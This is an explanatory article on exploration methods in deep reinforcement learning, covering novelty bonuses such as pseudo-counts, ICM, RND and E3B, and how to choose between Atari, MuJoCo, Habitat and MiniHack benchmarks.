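# Benchmarks for exploration in deep reinforcement learning: Atari games, MuJoCo robot tasks and Habitat navigation

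## Exploration and the methods being compared

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks, so the program can work from raw input such as the pixels of a video game. Exploration means collecting experience that reveals something new about the environment, rather than exploiting what the program has already learned. Researchers have proposed many exploration methods and usually compare them on Atari games, on robots simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo, or in scanned houses in the simulator Habitat.

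### Basic terms

The *agent* is the learning program, and the *environment* is whatever it interacts with. A *state* is a complete description of the environment at one moment, while an *observation* leaves some of it out. Notation often blurs the two, according to OpenAI's introductory tutorial *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, and papers on exploration write "state" for what is really a game screen or a camera image. At each step the agent chooses an *action*. Atari has a finite list of joystick moves, whereas a robot's actions are vectors of real numbers, and some learning algorithms work with only one of the two. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ when it gives each action $a$ a probability in state $s$. After each action, the environment returns a new observation and a *reward*, which is a single number. An *episode* is one run from a starting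 state to an ending, such as the loss of the last life or a time limit, after which the environment resets.

The agent tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of rewards from now on, in which later rewards usually count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which is between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. In an example with $\gamma = 0.99$ from Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. At 300 steps, the same reward is worth about 0.05. This matters for exploration because, as Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, rewards in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play.

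Many agents choose actions by estimating $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. Much Atari research builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that outputs these estimates. The *greedy* action is the one with the highest estimate. The quality of the estimates is limited by the rewards the agent has found. An agent can learn from almost any behaviour when it receives *dense reward*, which arrives at nearly every step, but it can play for a very long time and learn nothing about the task under *sparse reward*, which is zero almost everywhere.

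### Why random action fails when reward is sparse

Take a chain of states with two actions in each. One action moves the agent to the next state and the other ends the episode, and the only reward, 1, lies at the far end. Suppose the agent must choose right $n$ times running and chooses by coin toss. Its chance of success in one episode is

$$\underbrace{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times \dots \times \tfrac12}_{n} = 2^{-n},$$

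so it needs $2^n$ episodes on average to see the reward once. Ten choices take about a thousand episodes and twenty take about a million. Fifty take $1.1 \times 10^{15}$, which no simulator will deliver. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) uses this version of the chain (there a chain of $N$ states needs $N-1$ right choices, hence an exponent of $N-1$).

A coin toss can model a learning agent until its first success, because every episode before then returns zero and the agent has no evidence that any action is better than another. The same paper plots the returns of a random policy run for 50,000 episodes in several environments. In Montezuma's Revenge, much as in the chain, nearly every episode gave the same result.

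The number of episodes grows exponentially because of how the agent explores, not because of the task. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) show this in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* with a variant of the chain called deep-sea exploration. The agent starts at the top left of an $N \times N$ grid and moves down one row per step, going either left or right. It reaches the chest in the bottom right corner only if it moves right at every step. An agent that remembers which action went right in each cell, and repeats it, reaches the chest within $N$ episodes and needs $(N+1)/2$ on average. For $N = 50$ that is about 26 episodes, compared with $2^{50}$ for an agent that acts at random. (The paper gives $2^{50}$ as "over a quintillion", which is too high by a factor of nearly a thousand.) The task also gives a small penalty for each move right along the diagonal, so an agent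 that always follows its current best estimates learns to stay away from the chest.

Small details of such a chain determine whether it tests exploration. In the experiments with Double Uncertain Value Networks, an agent that took a random action 5% of the time never learned the chain when the correct action in each state was set at random, but solved it when the correct action was the same in every state. A neural network tends to generalise, so it can easily come to output "right" everywhere by accident. The deep-sea task avoids this by randomising which action means "right" in each cell.

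Another common version, from *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), adds a decoy reward of 0.001 at the left end, next to where the agent starts. The reward of 1 is at the right end, $N$ states along. The agent has to give up the small known reward to find the large one.

### Randomness in the actions or in the weights

The oldest and simplest method is *ε-greedy*: take the action thought best, except for a random action with small probability $\varepsilon$. With $|A|$ available actions,

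$$\pi(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} 1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/|A| & \text{if } a \text{ is the greedy action} \\ \varepsilon/|A| & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

On the chain with two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, an agent whose estimates favor the wrong action in some state picks the right one there only 2.5% of the time, compared with 50% if it chose uniformly at random. Osband and colleagues call methods like ε-greedy dithering. They object that such methods keep trying actions the agent already has good reason to think are bad, which wastes much of the exploration. An earlier paper, *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014), showed that on a chain the losses from ε-greedy grow exponentially with the number of states. ε-greedy is still the standard baseline because it takes almost no extra computation and works well enough where reward is easy to find.

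Robots with continuous actions can't explore by picking a random action from a list. They usually use a Gaussian policy instead, $a = \mu(s) + \sigma(s) \odot z$, where the network supplies the mean action $\mu$, $z$ is fresh random noise at each step, $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. This is also dithering, because the noise at each step is independent of the noise at the next.

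Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, moved the randomness from the actions into the weights of the network. An ordinary layer computes $y = wx + b$ from its input $x$. A noisy layer computes

$$y = (\mu^w + \sigma^w \odot \xi^w)\,x + \mu^b + \sigma^b \odot \xi^b,$$

where $\xi^w$ and $\xi^b$ are random numbers with mean zero. Training adjusts the $\sigma$ terms along with the $\mu$ terms, so the network can turn its own noise down, or up, weight by weight. The agent then acts greedily on the noisy estimates and needs no $\varepsilon$. One draw of the noise shifts behaviour in many states at once and in a consistent way, which ε-greedy cannot do.

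How long that consistency lasts depends on the underlying algorithm. In the version built on A3C, which trains a policy directly, the agent keeps the same noise for several steps. In the DQN version, it draws new noise before every action and so loses part of the advantage. *Provable and Practical* (2023) tested noisy networks on the decoy chain at lengths from 25 to 100, with 20 seeds (independent training runs), and their performance dropped quickly as the chain grew.

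Redrawing is probably only part of the explanation. Bootstrapped DQN keeps several value estimates and follows one of them for a whole episode, but its performance still dropped quickly in the same test. In its own paper, it was the only method that scaled well to long chains. The original experiment allowed 2,000 episodes, while the later one allowed 100,000 steps, or roughly 900 episodes at a chain length of 100. A method's ranking can therefore depend on the set-up, even on a toy problem.

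### Bonuses for novelty

Most of the methods in these comparisons leave the choice of actions to an ordinary learning algorithm and change the reward instead. The agent trains on

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{env}} + \beta\, b,$$

where $r_{\text{env}}$ is the environment's reward, $b$ is an *exploration bonus* (or *intrinsic reward*) that the agent computes for itself, and $\beta$ sets how much the bonus counts. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, write several of the bonuses below in this one form in order to compare them on Atari. The bonus is usually higher in states the agent has seen less. On the chain it gives the agent something to learn from long before the first real reward, since each new state pays a little.

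With the bonus added, the agent no longer maximises the task reward alone. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that a bonus that never fades can make the trained policy differ from the best one. Some implementations therefore shrink $\beta$ over time. Others divide the bonus by a running estimate of its spread, because its size varies widely between environments and over training.

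Bonuses also differ in the memory they use. A *global bonus* measures novelty against everything the agent has seen during training, while an *episodic bonus* measures it against the current episode only. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, found that the two succeed in different settings, depending on how much the episodes have in common. A *singleton environment* is the same in every episode, as one Atari game is, while a *contextual environment* changes between episodes, for instance by putting the agent in a different house each time.

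**Counts and pseudo-counts.** If there are few enough states to list, the agent can count its visits $N(s)$ to each and set

$$b(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}.$$

Count-based methods divide the exploration bonus by the square root of the number of times the agent has visited a state. They use the square root because the uncertainty in an average shrinks at that rate as observations accumulate. The bonus on the fourth visit is therefore half the bonus on the first, and on the hundredth it is a tenth. Counting fails on images because hardly any state occurs twice, so almost every count stays at zero or one.

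Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, got round this with a density model, a model that assigns a probability to each screen given the screens so far. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it, and $\rho'$ its probability after the model has seen it once more. If these were plain frequencies, with $\hat N$ sightings out of $\hat n$, they would obey

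$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}.$$

Solving the two equations for $\hat N$ gives the *pseudo-count*:

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1 - \rho')}{\rho' - \rho}.$$

A screen seen twice in 100 observations has $\rho = 0.02$ and $\rho' = 3/101 \approx 0.0297$, and the formula returns the correct count of 2. With a model that generalises, a new screen can get a count above zero if it resembles familiar ones. For Atari, Bellemare and colleagues used the bonus $\beta(\hat N + 0.01)^{-1/2}$ with $\beta = 0.05$, where the 0.01 keeps the bonus finite when $\hat N$ is zero.

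In a test on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time it happened. It stayed below the pseudo-count for the start position, which the chicken occupied far more often. But the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, and the ratio between them also differed from the true ratio, so they track familiarity but should not be read as numbers of visits.

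**The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM).** Instead of counting, an agent can try to predict what its action will do and take a large error as a sign of novelty. Predicting pixels is a bad way to do this. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze: the agent will never predict them well, so they would go on paying a bonus although they have nothing to do with it. ICM therefore predicts in a space of learned features, and it trains three parts together:

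- An encoder $\phi$ turns each observation into a vector of features.
- An inverse model takes the features of two successive observations, $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$, and guesses which action came between them.
- A forward model takes $\phi(s_t)$ and the action $a_t$, and predicts the next features, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$.

The bonus is the forward model's error, with a scaling factor $\eta$:

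$$b_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\bigl\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \bigr\rVert^2.$$

The inverse model shapes the features. Leaves moving in the wind don't help it predict the agent's action, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them. Pathak and colleagues tested ICM on the shooter VizDoom and on Super Mario Bros, and Ali Taïga and colleagues later compared it with other methods on Atari.

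**Random network distillation (RND).** Burda and colleagues also use prediction error, but they change what the agent has to predict. They create a *target* network $f$ with random weights and never train it. A second network, the *predictor* $\hat f$, learns to reproduce the target's output on the observations the agent meets. The bonus is the remaining error:

$$b(s) = \bigl\lVert \hat f(s) - f(s) \bigr\rVert^2.$$

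The predictor's error is small on familiar observations, because it has been trained on them, and large on new ones. The target's output is meaningless in itself, but it is a deterministic function of the current observation, which removes one cause of error unrelated to novelty. An agent can still end up seeking out noise in other ways.

RND's bonus would vanish if the predictor were good enough to copy the target everywhere, including on observations it had never seen. Burda and colleagues tested for this on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, plus a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on unseen examples of that digit fell as the number of training examples rose, so the error gave a rough count of similar images seen in training. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), a later variant, draws the target's output from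 a normal distribution to correct inconsistencies in RND's bonus.

Besides the bonus formula, RND as published scales its inputs carefully, because the random target cannot adapt to them. The agent also estimates the values of reward and bonus separately. It continues the bonus return past "game over", so that dying on the way to a new room does not erase the value of finding it. Continuing the return affects how the agent adds up future bonuses, but RND's measure of novelty is global either way, like those of pseudo-counts and ICM.

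**The elliptical episodic bonus (E3B).** Several methods for contextual environments include a count of visits within the current episode in their exploration bonus, either as a factor or as an added term. In *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) removed the count from three of these methods, and all three failed to learn. But the count fails when every observation is unique. In MiniHack, a set of tasks in randomly generated dungeons, the observation includes a time counter, which alone made one of the three methods, NovelD, fail.

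E3B replaces the count with a quantity that works on continuous features. It takes an encoder $\phi$ trained with an inverse model, as in ICM. Write $v_i = \phi(s_i)$ for the features of the episode's $i$-th state. At step $t$ the method first adds up the earlier states in a matrix,

$$C = \lambda I + v_1 v_1^\top + v_2 v_2^\top + \dots + v_{t-1} v_{t-1}^\top,$$

and then measures the current state against it:

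$$b_t = v_t^\top C^{-1} v_t.$$

The matrix $C$ records the directions in feature space that the episode has already covered. The bonus is larger for states whose features point in less-covered directions. The term $\lambda I$, a small multiple of the identity matrix, makes $C$ invertible. $C$ resets to $\lambda I$ at the start of each episode, which makes the bonus episodic.

The link with counting appears when each state has its own *one-hot* code, a vector with a 1 in that state's position and 0 everywhere else. Then $\phi(s)\phi(s)^\top$ is a matrix with a single 1 on the diagonal, in the place belonging to $s$. Adding these up over the episode puts the number of visits to each state, $N_e(s)$, on the diagonal and leaves zeros elsewhere. The inverse of a diagonal matrix just inverts each entry, and multiplying by the one-hot code on both sides picks out the entry for the current state:

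$$b(s) = \frac{1}{N_e(s) + \lambda} \approx \frac{1}{N_e(s)}.$$

Here $N_e(s)$ counts the earlier visits in the episode, so a state's first appearance gives a bonus of $1/\lambda$. If $\lambda = 0.1$, the bonuses for successive visits are 10, 0.91, 0.48 and 0.32. The bonus falls faster than $1/\sqrt{N}$. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that bonuses no larger than a multiple of $1/N$ explore too little to guarantee near-optimal learning. That proof is about counts over all of training and does not cover a count that restarts with every episode.

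### Search from saved states

Another family of methods explores by *state reset*, which means returning the simulator to a saved earlier state, without any policy trained on a bonus. These methods keep an archive of states they have reached. They pick one, restore it, try actions from there (possibly random), and save any new states they reach. Go-Explore and GowU, both important on Atari, belong to this family.

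If the search on the chain always restores the furthest state reached so far, each attempt has an even chance of getting one link further, so the whole chain takes about $2n$ attempts instead of $2^n$. For $n = 50$, that is about 100 attempts. The gain depends on restoring saved states, which an agent in the real world could not do and most bonus methods do without. Burda and colleagues therefore list methods with access to the emulator's state separately from their own, and Ali Taïga and colleagues name the mixing of runs with and without resets as one reason published Atari comparisons are hard to interpret.

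### The three platforms

The Arcade Learning Environment runs about 60 Atari 2600 games. The agent observes the screen, chooses joystick moves and receives changes in the score as reward. Each game is a singleton environment. The best-known test of exploration among them is Montezuma's Revenge, whose first level has 24 rooms with many traps and very few rewards.

MuJoCo simulates the physics of jointed bodies, and the agent controls a robot's joints through continuous actions. Many standard MuJoCo tasks have dense reward, so researchers often make the reward sparse to test exploration, as *Exploration by Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) did.

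Habitat places the agent inside three-dimensional scans of real buildings, such as those in the HM3D collection, and the agent sees them through a simulated camera. Habitat is a contextual environment because the house can change from one episode to the next. Henaff and colleagues used it to test E3B without any environment reward.

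## Deciding which kind of exploration to test

Researchers use "exploration" for at least three abilities, and none of the three platforms tests all of them well. An evaluator needs to decide which ability to test before choosing a platform, because a method that does well at one ability can do badly at another.

### Three abilities called exploration

On the hard Atari games, the world is the same in every episode, and the difficulty is reaching a reward for the first time. The agent can fail thousands of times during training. Once it has learned a route to the reward, it no longer needs to explore, because the reward will be in the same place in the next episode. Such sparse rewards are usually far from the start, but Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi (2023), in *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also count a nearby reward as sparse if it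 exists for only a few steps. Some MuJoCo tasks have sparse rewards too, such as Ant-UMaze, where a four-legged robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal in a U-shaped maze.

Standard MuJoCo locomotion tasks such as HalfCheetah don't require the agent to search for reward. HalfCheetah's two-legged robot earns reward at every step for moving forwards, but it can still settle into a poor way of moving, such as sliding along on its back, and stay there because every small change lowers its reward. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes this problem, in which a deceptive reward traps the agent in a local optimum, from the problem of zero reward, which gives the agent nothing to learn from. Exploration in HalfCheetah means keeping behaviour varied enough to escape the local optimum. A higher score may come from better exploration, but it may also come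 from better value estimates or a better learning rate.

A novelty bonus can hurt performance when the reward already guides the agent well. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested this with ten seeds on MysteryPath, a grid that the agent must cross along an invisible path. Any step off the path sends it back to the start. When only success earned a reward, the E3B bonus raised the success rate of agents with one kind of memory network, RetNet, from 16% to 56%. When each bit of progress along the path also earned a reward of 0.1, E3B lowered the success rate of RetNet agents from 75% to 61%.

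With an equally dense reward for re-entering known tiles, success was 7% without a bonus and 55% with E3B, so the frequency of the reward was not what mattered. Forward speed is close to the goal of a locomotion task, so a novelty bonus will probably add little there. A small gain there would not be evidence against using the same bonus on a task with sparse rewards.

Habitat tests a third ability, searching an unfamiliar place. The evaluator trains an agent in one set of houses, then runs it for a single episode in a house it has never seen. Knowing where things were in the training houses doesn't help there, but the agent can reuse a way of searching, such as going through doorways and not returning to rooms it has already seen.

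Such a skill needs memory within the episode as well as a suitable bonus. On MysteryPath with sparse reward, E3B raised success from 17% to 63% with the best memory network, but only from 14% to 18% with a GRU, a standard recurrent network. Without memory, the agent's success rate fell from 6% to zero. A poor result in an unseen house may therefore be due to the agent's memory rather than its exploration bonus.

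### One map or many

A contextual environment has a *context* that changes between episodes, such as the house in Habitat or the random number that generates a dungeon. The agent tries to maximise its return averaged over contexts. Habitat experiments typically use 20 to 1,000 houses, while the number of dungeons that can be generated is practically unlimited.

In a 2023 study of global and episodic bonuses, Henaff and colleagues varied the number of contexts directly. They used MultiRoom, a MiniHack task where the agent must cross a series of rooms to reach a goal. The walls are lava and touching them ends the episode, so an agent without a bonus scores close to zero. Both bonuses were based on visit counts for the agent's position. The global bonus was the usual $1/\sqrt{N}$, and the episodic bonus was 1 on the first visit in an episode and 0 after that.

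The mean rewards over five seeds were:

| Number of maps | Global bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 |

Results varied a lot between seeds in some rows, so the changes in the episodic column mean little. The fall in the global column is much too large to be noise, and it recurred in two variants of the task. When the number of maps went from one to unlimited, the global bonus's score fell from 0.72 to −0.23 with locked doors and from 0.99 to zero with moving monsters. The episodic bonus's score hardly changed in either variant.

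The order was the opposite on Corridors, a task with several dead ends and one way out. Henaff and colleagues ran it with a single fixed map. The global bonus scored 0.96 and the episodic bonus 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.68 across seeds.

To see why, suppose there are $M$ corridors, each so long that walking it takes the whole episode, and only one has a reward at the end. Every corridor contains the same number of new positions, so the total episodic bonus is the same for each, and it doesn't shrink from one episode to the next. The agent can settle on any of them, and its chance of settling on the right one is $1/M$. A global bonus shrinks in the corridor the agent has been using until the bonus in another is larger, so the agent eventually tries them all.

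### Why the ranking reverses

Which bonus works better depends on what it counts as well as on the number of maps. When Henaff and colleagues ran MultiRoom with unlimited maps but counted the game's text messages instead of positions, the global bonus scored 0.99, up from 0.00, and the episodic bonus scored 0.59. The message "The door opens!" means progress on every map, whereas a given position can be next to the goal on one map and far from it on another.

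They make this precise with a value for each feature. Let $\psi(s)$ be the feature that the bonus counts, and let $V^\star(s)$ be the return of the best policy from state $s$. The value of a feature $z$ in context $c$ is the lowest value of any reachable state that has this feature:

$$V_c(z) = \inf_{s \in c,\; \psi(s) = z} V^\star(s).$$

On the MultiRoom maps, a position $k$ steps from the goal has value $0.9^k$. A position five steps from the goal on one map has value 0.59, but if the goal is 40 steps from it on the next map, its value there is 0.015. A global bonus carries over between episodes and wears off as the agent revisits a position, so the agent has little reason to go back if a later map has its goal there. An episodic bonus resets each episode and rewards the agent for covering the whole map every time, which works only if the episode is long enough.

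To measure how much the values change, Henaff and colleagues drew two contexts at random and took the cosine similarity of their value functions, which is 1 if the two have the same shape. The average similarity was 0.198 for positions on unlimited maps. For messages, it was 0.951 on MultiRoom and 0.991 on KeyRoom, a task about finding a key and opening a door. The global bonus also did well on KeyRoom, scoring 0.97 against 0.89 for the episodic bonus.

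They also report that the similarity falls along with the global bonus's score as maps are added: 0.465 with three maps, 0.358 with five and 0.278 with ten. These figures add less than they seem to. With $n$ maps, the two draws pick the same map with probability $1/n$, and

$$\frac1n + \Bigl(1 - \frac1n\Bigr) \times 0.198$$

gives exactly those three numbers. They reflect the number of maps and nothing else about them. The message experiment is better evidence for the theory, because it changed the feature and left the maps alone.

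An evaluator needs to know what a bonus counts, as well as whether it is "global" or "episodic". In the paper that introduced E3B, Henaff and colleagues tested NovelD, which rewards an increase in RND's novelty, but only on the first visit in an episode. When they defined a visit by position, NovelD solved MultiRoom but failed on Freeze, a task that requires using a magic object. Defining a visit by message reversed these results.

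The theory is also hard to apply in advance, because computing the similarity requires knowing the best policy's values in every context. With learned features, even guessing the similarity is difficult.

### Multiplying the two bonuses

If the evaluator cannot tell which bonus suits a task, one option is to multiply them:

$$b_{\text{combined}} = b_{\text{episodic}} \times b_{\text{global}}.$$

In Corridors, every position along a new corridor has an episodic bonus of 1, so the global bonus determines which corridor gives the largest combined bonus. In MultiRoom with positions, the global bonus shrinks at about the same rate everywhere, so the episodic bonus determines where the combined bonus is largest. The product of the two bonuses scored 0.91 on Corridors and 0.83 on MultiRoom with unlimited maps, close to the better single bonus in each case (0.96 and 0.87). With messages, the product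 scored 0.99 on KeyRoom and 0.97 on MultiRoom.

Henaff and colleagues then tried versions that need no counting on 16 MiniHack tasks. Multiplying E3B by RND or by NovelD's global part clearly improved on E3B alone, in both the median and the mean of the middle half of the results. Adding the bonuses instead gave no meaningful improvement. They attribute this to the global bonus shrinking throughout training while the episodic one resets, so in a sum the episodic bonus soon outweighs the global one. In a product, the global bonus still affects which states earn a larger reward, however small it gets.

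### Montezuma's Revenge and Habitat

The same study tested whether the reversal also appears when the agent sees images. On Montezuma's Revenge, a singleton environment, RND did well and E3B did poorly. On Habitat, the agents trained on the bonus alone and were then scored on how much of an unseen house they revealed. There, E3B did well while RND and ICM did poorly. The product of E3B and RND nearly matched RND on Montezuma's Revenge, and on Habitat it beat the global bonuses but fell short of E3B. This makes it a reasonable choice for an unknown task.

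These results fit the theory, but they are weaker evidence for it than the MiniHack experiments. Each method had only three seeds. RND and E3B also measure novelty in different ways, so the bonus's memory is not the only difference between them. E3B's encoder differed between the two platforms. On Habitat it was trained with an inverse model, but on Montezuma's Revenge the researchers used a fixed random network because it worked better there. In the E3B paper's MiniHack tests, a fixed random encoder had done significantly worse than the trained one.

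Henaff and colleagues also ran a cleaner test of memory in that paper. They kept E3B's formula but computed it over all of training instead of one episode, and performance on MiniHack dropped significantly.

A global bonus isn't always better in a fixed world, either. In the E3B paper, both E3B and ICM solved two sparse-reward versions of a VizDoom task with a single fixed map. A global bonus can also fail in a fixed world if the agent has to retrace its steps. Catacora Ocana and colleagues describe an experiment by Roderick and colleagues on Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent must fetch a key in the first room and carry it back to a door. With the usual six lives, an agent with a pseudo-count bonus found around 15 rooms. It avoided the walk back by dying after it picked up the key, which returned it to the start still holding the key. With one life, it never left the first room, because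 the way back led through positions whose bonus had already worn off.

### Evidence from other groups

Other researchers' results mostly support the finding that episodic bonuses do better when the map keeps changing. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Intrinsic Reward for Exploration in Procedurally Generated Environments*, tested combinations of episodic and global bonuses on MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds with rooms, keys and doors. Episodic bonuses alone matched or beat the best earlier methods, while global bonuses alone made hardly any progress. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, found RND almost useless on eight MiniGrid tasks. NovelD did much better than its episodic count alone, which suggests that a global part can still help when multiplied by an episodic one.

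Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) got more mixed results with *RLeXplore*, a library that reimplements eight bonuses. When the agent played a random level of Super Mario Bros in each episode, E3B and RIDE, another bonus with an episodic count, were the best single bonuses. But on 200 generated mazes from the Procgen benchmark, ICM scored 5.90, RND 5.00 and E3B 4.10. In earlier published results for the same mazes, E3B scored highest, with 3.00 against 2.50 for ICM and 1.70 for RND. RND also solved 60% of episodes on DoorKey-16×16, one of the MiniGrid tasks that Jiang and colleagues used.

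Implementation probably explains part of the disagreement. When Yuan and colleagues tested RND on Super Mario Bros, it scored zero unless they normalised its inputs with a running mean and standard deviation. A global bonus can therefore look useless because of how it was implemented, not because of the number of maps.

Another problem with the mazes is that changing them between episodes made the goal easier to find, so the task was no longer much of a test of exploration. In a single fixed maze, the agent without a bonus never found the goal. When the maze changed, it found the goal half the time because some mazes had the goal close to the start, and the bonuses gave no significant improvement. MultiRoom avoids this problem because the agent without a bonus scores near zero however many maps there are. Anyone who varies the number of worlds should run an agent without a bonus at each setting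 to check that the task still tests exploration.

The separate studies by Wang, Jiang and Yuan and their colleagues did not repeat the Habitat experiment, so they provide no direct evidence about it. Malegaonkar and colleagues (2026) tested only bonuses with an episodic part and found that the benefit depended on the reward and the agent's memory. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) added an episodic count bonus to agents that learn one task after another, but the bonus did not help consistently over 20 runs. An episodic bonus is therefore not a safe default for every task that changes.

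### Matching the question to a platform

A claim that a method explores well in general needs at least one fixed world and one that changes. For narrower claims, one platform is often enough:

| Question | Suitable platform | Main result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent find a rare reward in a fixed world, from images? | A hard Atari game such as Montezuma's Revenge | Game score and how much training it took |
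| Can it do so with continuous actions? | MuJoCo with sparse reward, such as Ant-UMaze | Success rate, next to an agent without a bonus |
| Does varied behaviour help it escape a poor solution when reward is dense? | Standard MuJoCo locomotion, such as HalfCheetah | Return, with only the exploration method changed |
| Has it learned to search places it has never seen? | Habitat with separate training and test houses | Coverage in the test houses |
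| Does the method still work as the number of worlds grows? | MiniHack MultiRoom with 1 to unlimited maps | Reward for each number of maps, with and without the bonus |
| Does one method work in both fixed and changing worlds? | Montezuma's Revenge and Habitat | Each result separately, with the same encoder if possible |

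## Atari: choosing games and reading scores

Only a few of the available Atari games are hard tests of whether an agent can find a rare reward in a fixed world. Scores on one of them, Montezuma's Revenge, have risen from zero to hundreds of thousands since 2015, and the largest jumps came when researchers let the agent return to saved states.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

Nearly all Atari research uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), sometimes called the Atari Learning Environment. Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and Bowling introduced it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). ALE runs the original games in Stella, an open-source emulator of the Atari 2600 console. The agent receives the screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and chooses among 18 actions: nine joystick positions, each with or without the fire button. The reward is usually the change in the score from one frame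 to the next, and the episode ends when the game does. ALE can also save and restore the emulator's state and send the agent the contents of the console's memory as well as the screen.

The emulated console produces 60 frames per second. Most agents choose an action once every four frames and repeat it in between, a setting known as *action repeat*. A run of 200 million frames therefore contains 50 million decisions, and would take about 39 days at normal playing speed. Some papers count frames and others count decisions, so anyone comparing training budgets has to check which unit each paper uses, because the two differ by a factor of four. Agents also usually shrink each screen to 84 × 84 grey pixels and take the last four as input, which shows which way objects are moving.

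*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) gives three reasons for testing agents on Atari games: the games are varied, people find them challenging, and an independent party made them, so experimenters could not design them to suit a method. Experimenters can still choose the games that suit a method, and exploration is not the main difficulty in most Atari games.

### The seven hard games

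The usual list of hard games comes from the 2016 paper in which Bellemare and colleagues introduced pseudo-counts. They called a game hard if a DQN agent with ε-greedy exploration did badly on it, and separated the hard games with dense reward from those with sparse reward. The sparse group has seven games. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, give scores on all seven for human players and for Rainbow, an agent that adds several improvements to DQN but no novelty bonus:

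| Game | Main difficulty | Human | Rainbow after 25 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Crossing ten lanes of traffic before any reward | 29.6 | 32 |
| Gravitar | Steering a spaceship and shooting accurately | 3,351 | 2,405 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Long sequences of keys and doors | 4,753 | 544 |
| Pitfall! | Very few rewards, penalties, rooms that look alike | 6,464 | −7 |
| Private Eye | Long routes through a city to find items | 69,571 | 1,573 |
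| Solaris | Space combat over a large map | 12,326 | 2,093 |
| Venture | Enemies that chase a slow player | 1,188 | 1,513 |

The label "hard" is based on what DQN could not do at the time and is now out of date. Rainbow beats the human score on Freeway and Venture without any special exploration method. Ali Taïga and colleagues found that ε-greedy matches exploration bonuses on most of the seven hard games. Freeway is now a particularly poor choice. Rainbow reached 32 after 2.5 million steps and was still at 32 after 25 million, so a better method has almost no room to show an improvement.

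In **Montezuma's Revenge**, the agent must fetch a key without touching a skull or falling too far, carry it to a door, and then do the same across further rooms. The first key is worth 100 points and the first door 300, according to *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, estimate that reaching that key takes about 70 decisions. A score of 400 therefore means the agent has opened one door, and Rainbow's average of 544 is not much better.

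**Pitfall!** adds penalties. An agent that moves at random loses points by running into rolling logs long before it finds any treasure, so it learns from the score to avoid hazards. Rainbow's score rose from −26 after 250,000 steps to −7 after 2.5 million and stayed there, probably because it had learned to lose fewer points rather than to find treasure. The rooms also look alike, so any novelty bonus computed from the screen may be small even when the agent enters a new room.

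In **Private Eye**, the player is a detective who needs a gun early in the case. Lintunen and Machado estimate that getting it takes about 600 correct decisions in sequence. **Venture** instead requires speed, because enemies pursue a player who lingers in a room. An agent that explores thoroughly but slowly will die before it finds the treasure.

Another common selection is the *challenging set* of ten games. It contains all of the seven except Gravitar, plus Beam Rider, Pong, Skiing and Surround. The set includes games where exploration is hard and games where it is hard to work out which earlier action earned a reward, so an average score over the set reflects both difficulties.

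Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, learns skills that each run for many steps, such as crossing a room and climbing down a ladder. One variant used these skills only to explore and did not learn how valuable each skill was. It was competitive on the games that are hardest to explore, but did worse than the full agent over the whole set. Someone who looked only at the average might conclude that the variant explores badly.

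### Montezuma's Revenge scores since 2015

The original DQN scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. An agent using pseudo-counts made the first big improvement in 2016, reaching about 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. RND passed the human score in 2018.

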